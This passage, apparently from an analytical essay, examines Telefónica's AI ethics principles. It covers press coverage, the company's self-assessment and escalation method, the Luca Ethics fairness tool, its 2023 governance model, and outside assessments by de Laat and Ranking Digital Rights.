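The trade press mostly restated the release. Moore's *Telefonica reveals its rulebook for AI*, on the technology site TechRadar, quoted the chairman's remarks and repeated as fact the company's claim to be among the first. National Technology News' *Telefonica commits to ethical* attributed the claim to Telefónica. Digital Watch's *Telefonica adopts ethical principles to guide its AI work* is a neutral one-paragraph summary. None of the three quoted an outside expert or examined how the promised assessments would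 work.

The coverage also made the promises sound firmer than they were. Moore reported that AI systems must "provide fair results", but Telefónica had promised only to seek them. National Technology News said the principles included checking suppliers' systems and data. It was probably copying the press release, which had already overstated that clause.

Independent criticism of the principles is scarce in both English and Spanish. The nearest thing in Spanish is Ortega Klein's *Geopolítica de la ética en Inteligencia Artificial* (2020), a working paper from the Real Instituto Elcano, a Madrid think tank. He called Telefónica's proposals on ethics and digital wellbeing "constructive", but his footnote cites the Manifesto for a New Digital Deal, not the AI principles. He thought companies' strong presence in public debates on AI ethics could distort those debates, even if it also brought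 in practical experience, and he suspected some funders of AI ethics of wanting mainly to clean up their image. He did not direct either criticism at Telefónica.

### Responsible AI by Design

Telefónica's method for applying the principles is called Responsible AI by Design. As Telefónica described it during the COVID-19 pandemic, a project goes through up to four steps:

1. The manager responsible for a product or service that uses AI or big data fills in an online questionnaire at the design stage. Its 12 questions cover all the principles, including possible risks to human rights. The manager then gets an email with the answers, recommendations and any issues to resolve or revisit.
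2. A manager who still has doubts about possible harm turns to the Responsible AI Champion, the contact person for questions about AI and ethics.
3. If that doesn't settle the matter, a group of experts from different parts of the company works on it with the manager.
4. If the issue turns out to be a potential risk to the company's reputation, it goes to the Responsible Business Office, which brings together the directors of the relevant departments.

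The test for the last step is odd because Telefónica's principles are about harm to people, yet a problem reaches the directors only if it could harm the company's reputation. The two harms often coincide, but not always. In the handset example, the experts might agree that the model treats the minority unfairly but think it unlikely that anyone outside would notice. They could still fix the model themselves, but on a literal reading of the test they would have no reason to tell the directors.

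To support the questionnaire, Telefónica offers employees a course on AI and ethics in Spanish, English or Portuguese. The full version takes about an hour, and a light version has three ten-minute modules. Business units that use AI also attend workshops on the escalation process. Benjamins and colleagues advised first training employees who design products or buy technology from other companies, and later staff such as call-centre agents, who may get customers' questions about AI.

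### Why there was no ethics committee

Telefónica rejected "control by committee" mainly for the sake of speed. Benjamins also argued that employees would learn more from handling ethical problems themselves, and that responsibility would motivate them better than limits imposed from above. He expected these habits to prepare the company for any later regulation. The 2019 paper acknowledged that even self-assessment might delay products slightly, but argued that wider public acceptance and fewer harmful mistakes would justify the delay.

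The obvious objection is that product teams judge their own work. They have launch dates to meet, and their answers to the questionnaire could cause a delay. The process can fail even when everyone acts in good faith, because escalation starts with a manager's doubt. A manager who believes that the handset model can't discriminate because ethnicity isn't one of its inputs would report nothing, even though postal code would still act as a proxy for ethnicity.

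The company's own researchers supplied the best evidence for this objection. Benjamins and colleagues wrote that most people think bias is intrinsic to the process that generates the data and "must not be altered". If that was also true of Telefónica's product managers, many of them would have mistaken a biased model for an accurate one. Training is meant to change their minds, but an hour-long course seems too little to correct a belief that the researchers called one of the main challenges.

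Telefónica logs every completed questionnaire for "inspection, statistics and actions if so required", which is a better safeguard. Someone outside the product team could check a sample of the logged answers against the models. Telefónica did not say who inspects the logs, how often, or what happens to a manager who answers carelessly. It could also easily use the logs to publish a yearly count of assessments, escalations and abandoned projects without revealing trade secrets.

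From 13 November to 15 December 2018, Telefónica ran a public competition on the responsible use of AI. It aimed to find out whether these problems were "limited to a few highly visible cases" or much more widespread, and to develop tools for detecting and reducing them. Neither the 2019 paper nor the later description of the method mentions what the entrants found.

### Luca Ethics and the other tools

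As Telefónica acknowledged, some of the 12 questions cannot be answered without software. A manager can say from memory what a model is for, but needs software to check whether its errors affect one group more than others.

Luca Ethics, which Telefónica built for this purpose, works on any existing model that sorts people or things into categories. It first measures the model's bias in several ways, then sets a separate decision threshold for each sensitive group to achieve "equal opportunity" with as little loss of performance as possible. In the handset example, equal opportunity means that reliable payers from the minority are as likely to get the phone as other reliable payers. The tool could therefore raise the risk score at which minority applicants are refused, until the error rates of 17.5% and 5% met somewhere in between.

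This addresses a gap in the principles, which include no measure of discrimination, but it has drawbacks. To apply separate thresholds, Telefónica has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and ethnicity is among the data that EU law protects most strictly. Some people would also object that two applicants with the same risk score could get different decisions. Equal opportunity is also only one standard of fairness. Benjamins and colleagues noted that the three main criteria in the research literature can't all be met at once. Somebody therefore has to choose between them, and the principles don't specify which to prefer.

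The 2019 paper contains no results from Luca Ethics, such as products tested, biases found or models corrected. The evidence for explainability is a little more concrete. Telefónica had a system that recommended phones to customers and generated sentences explaining which features led to the choice. Another product, Luca Comms, flagged unusual patterns in a business's communications and showed what would have had to be different for a data point to look normal. Both explanations are useful, but neither concerns a decision that significantly affects someone's life, for which the 2018 text made its strictest promise.

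### The 2023 governance model

Telefónica reorganised the method after a trial in 2022. The company said the trial tested "new roles", including a group of ethics experts, an AI Office and "RAI Champions" (RAI stands for responsible AI). It also tested a way of evaluating products and started training people for the roles.

The word "new" is surprising, because the earlier description already included a champion and a group of experts. The company may only have meant that it was expanding these roles, from one champion to several. But parts of the earlier description are in the future tense, such as that the self-assessment "will be integrated" into the three-level governance model. I suspect that the full escalation process was mostly still a plan before 2022, while the course and the questionnaire were already in use.

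The pilot resulted in the internal regulation of 1 December 2023. Business areas must now categorise the AI systems they develop, buy, use or sell, and apply the corresponding requirements. Ethics experts take part in the decision "where needed", and the group's compliance departments manage the process.

This partly answers the objection about self-judgement. Business areas still classify their own systems, so a team could place the handset model in too low a category. But compliance staff don't depend on the sales of a particular product, and a binding regulation gives them more authority than the champion had with a questionnaire and recommendations. It is unclear how much they use that authority. When Telefónica announced the regulation, it said only that it would start planning implementation in the following months and introduce the rules gradually.

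### De Laat's search and the charge of ethics washing

For his 2021 survey, de Laat searched the web for evidence that 24 companies were putting their AI principles into practice. For Telefónica, he recorded an AI ethics course and a self-assessment for employees, but listed no governance body, new software tools or outside research funding.

Many of the 24 companies did worse. He found nothing for seven of them, including Apple, Samsung and Deutsche Telekom, and half of the 24 had produced neither training materials nor tools. By contrast, Google, Microsoft and IBM had published large collections of guides and free software for detecting bias and explaining models.

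De Laat's entry for Telefónica is incomplete if the company's papers are accurate. It omits Luca Ethics, which belongs among the fairness tools and which Benjamins and colleagues had described in English in 2019. De Laat probably missed it rather than excluding it for being in-house, because he included proprietary tools from Facebook and Salesforce. The blank under governance is easier to defend, because he was mainly looking for ethics boards and advisory councils, and Telefónica had deliberately decided against one. Still, its expert group and Responsible Business Office might have justified a partial entry.

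The survey also addresses ethics washing, the charge that companies profess ethical principles to improve their image or avert regulation without changing what they do. De Laat argued that the companies' initiatives had not delayed or softened regulation, even if some companies had hoped they would, because governments and civil society kept up the pressure. He also rejected the view that technical tools merely distract from deeper conflicts over fairness, because a tool that offers several measures of fairness can help people argue about which one they want.

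However, he could not judge conduct inside the companies, such as whether they had halted any projects for ethical reasons or whether their products had become more responsible. The companies published their procedures but not the results, and he thought that only researchers with independent access could find out.

De Laat concluded overall that the charge seemed "misplaced" for the companies that had produced guidelines, checklists and, above all, software. He left the question open for those that had shown nothing publicly. Telefónica falls somewhere between the two groups. In his abstract, de Laat cleared only "some three of the largest" companies, and Telefónica was not one of them, but his discussion also gives some credit for checklists and training. Counting Luca Ethics would strengthen Telefónica's case.

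De Laat reported that Telefónica wanted regulators to act after problems appeared instead of setting rules in advance, and to let companies try out new products under supervision in "sandboxes". He read this as an attempt to soften EU rules that Telefónica had already accepted were coming. That is ordinary lobbying, and Benjamins's remark about preparing for regulation suggests that the company didn't expect its principles to prevent it.

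### Ranking Digital Rights

The most sustained outside scrutiny comes from Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), a non-profit research programme that scores technology and telecommunications companies on their published human rights policies. It uses 58 indicators covering governance, freedom of expression and privacy. According to RDR's *Methods & Standards*, each question under an indicator earns 100 points for full disclosure, 50 for partial disclosure and 0 otherwise. Companies can comment on their draft results, but RDR changes a score only if they point to a public document.

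RDR therefore scores what a company discloses, not what it does. A good policy earns points whether or not employees follow it, and a thorough internal review earns none if the company keeps it secret. Telefónica's scores are also based on the policies of the parent company and its Spanish business, so they reveal little about the group's customers in Germany or Brazil.

| Telefónica's score | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
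|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 49% | 57% | 57% |
| Governance | 82% | 85% | 80% |
| Freedom of expression | 35% | 42% | 39% |
| Privacy | 47% | 57% | 60% |

Telefónica came first among telecommunications companies in all three editions, as it had in 2019. That year, Ranking Digital Rights' *Telefónica, S.A* named it as one of only three companies to disclose human rights risk assessments of automated decision-making. RDR then added questions on algorithms and targeted advertising, which lowered most companies' scores in 2020. Telefónica had volunteered for the 2019 pilot of the new questions, which suggests some openness to scrutiny but also gave the company an early look at them.

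Ranking Digital Rights found that, of the companies in its 2020 ranking, only Telefónica and Vodafone had clearly committed to respecting human rights in how they develop and use algorithms. Only Telefónica also published operational policies on how staff should build and use them. This is probably the strongest praise the 2018 principles have received from outside the company, and it is for human rights language that many other companies left out.

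Telefónica (2021) publicised the result in a press release that mentioned the commitment on algorithms and a 4.3-point improvement on comparable questions, but not the overall score of 49%. It also said that its privacy information let customers "take control of their data", but RDR had said that customers had too few options for controlling how the company used their information, including for developing algorithms.

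The 2022 edition repeated the finding on AI and added that Telefónica was the only ranked company to conduct human rights impact assessments on every topic Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) covers, including algorithms. These assessments are structured reviews of how a company's activities may harm people's rights. Telefónica's disclosures earned it the highest privacy score of any ranked telecommunications company, but RDR criticised the company for taking part in TrustPID, a system that attaches identifiers to web users for advertising. Telefónica had also joined other operators in asking policymakers to stop Apple's Private Relay, which hides iPhone users' browsing from their network operator.

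In 2026, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) again called Telefónica the only telecommunications company to combine a human rights commitment on AI with operational policies. But in *Signal vs. noise*, RDR's essay on the sector's use of AI, Ucciferri found that six of the 12 ranked operators had such a commitment, and that Telenor and Deutsche Telekom had also published detailed policies. The two statements are consistent if "only" refers to having policies on both the development and the use of AI. RDR's *Executive Summary* (2026) credits Deutsche Telekom with a policy on development, Telenor with a framework for managing use, and Telefónica with both.

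Telefónica scored highest of the 12 operators on transparency about algorithms, but still scored below 50%. The average was 15%. None of the 12 told customers whether they could refuse to let the company use their data to develop algorithms. Ranking Digital Rights called most of the sector's AI commitments and principles "high-level and non-binding" in its press release, *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026).

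Telefónica's overall score stayed at 57% only because RDR re-evaluated some older answers, which offset a real decline. Its governance score fell for the first time since RDR began assessing the company in 2017. Telefónica had replaced BSR, a human rights consultancy, with Deloitte for its impact assessments and deleted its commitment to examine the effects of enforcing its own policies. RDR also objected that Telefónica had neither rejoined the Global Network Initiative, which it left in 2022, nor found a substitute. Companies and civil society groups work together in that organisation to protect users from improper government demands. Leaving it matters more for surveillance and censorship than for AI, but it removed one of the few outside checks on the company.

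The criticism most relevant to AI is that Telefónica weakened its commitment to use customer data only for the purpose it was collected for, and gave employees more freedom to infer new information about customers without promising customers a clear way to opt out. The handset model makes this kind of inference when it uses call records to predict who will pay. The looser policy may still be legal, since EU law allows some further uses of data, but it runs counter to the 2024 AI principles, which had just added purpose limitation.

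The 2026 edition covers policies in force on 31 August 2025, which include the 2024 text but not any changes Telefónica made after that date. RDR's report on the company does not mention the 2024 text's weaker wording on explainability.
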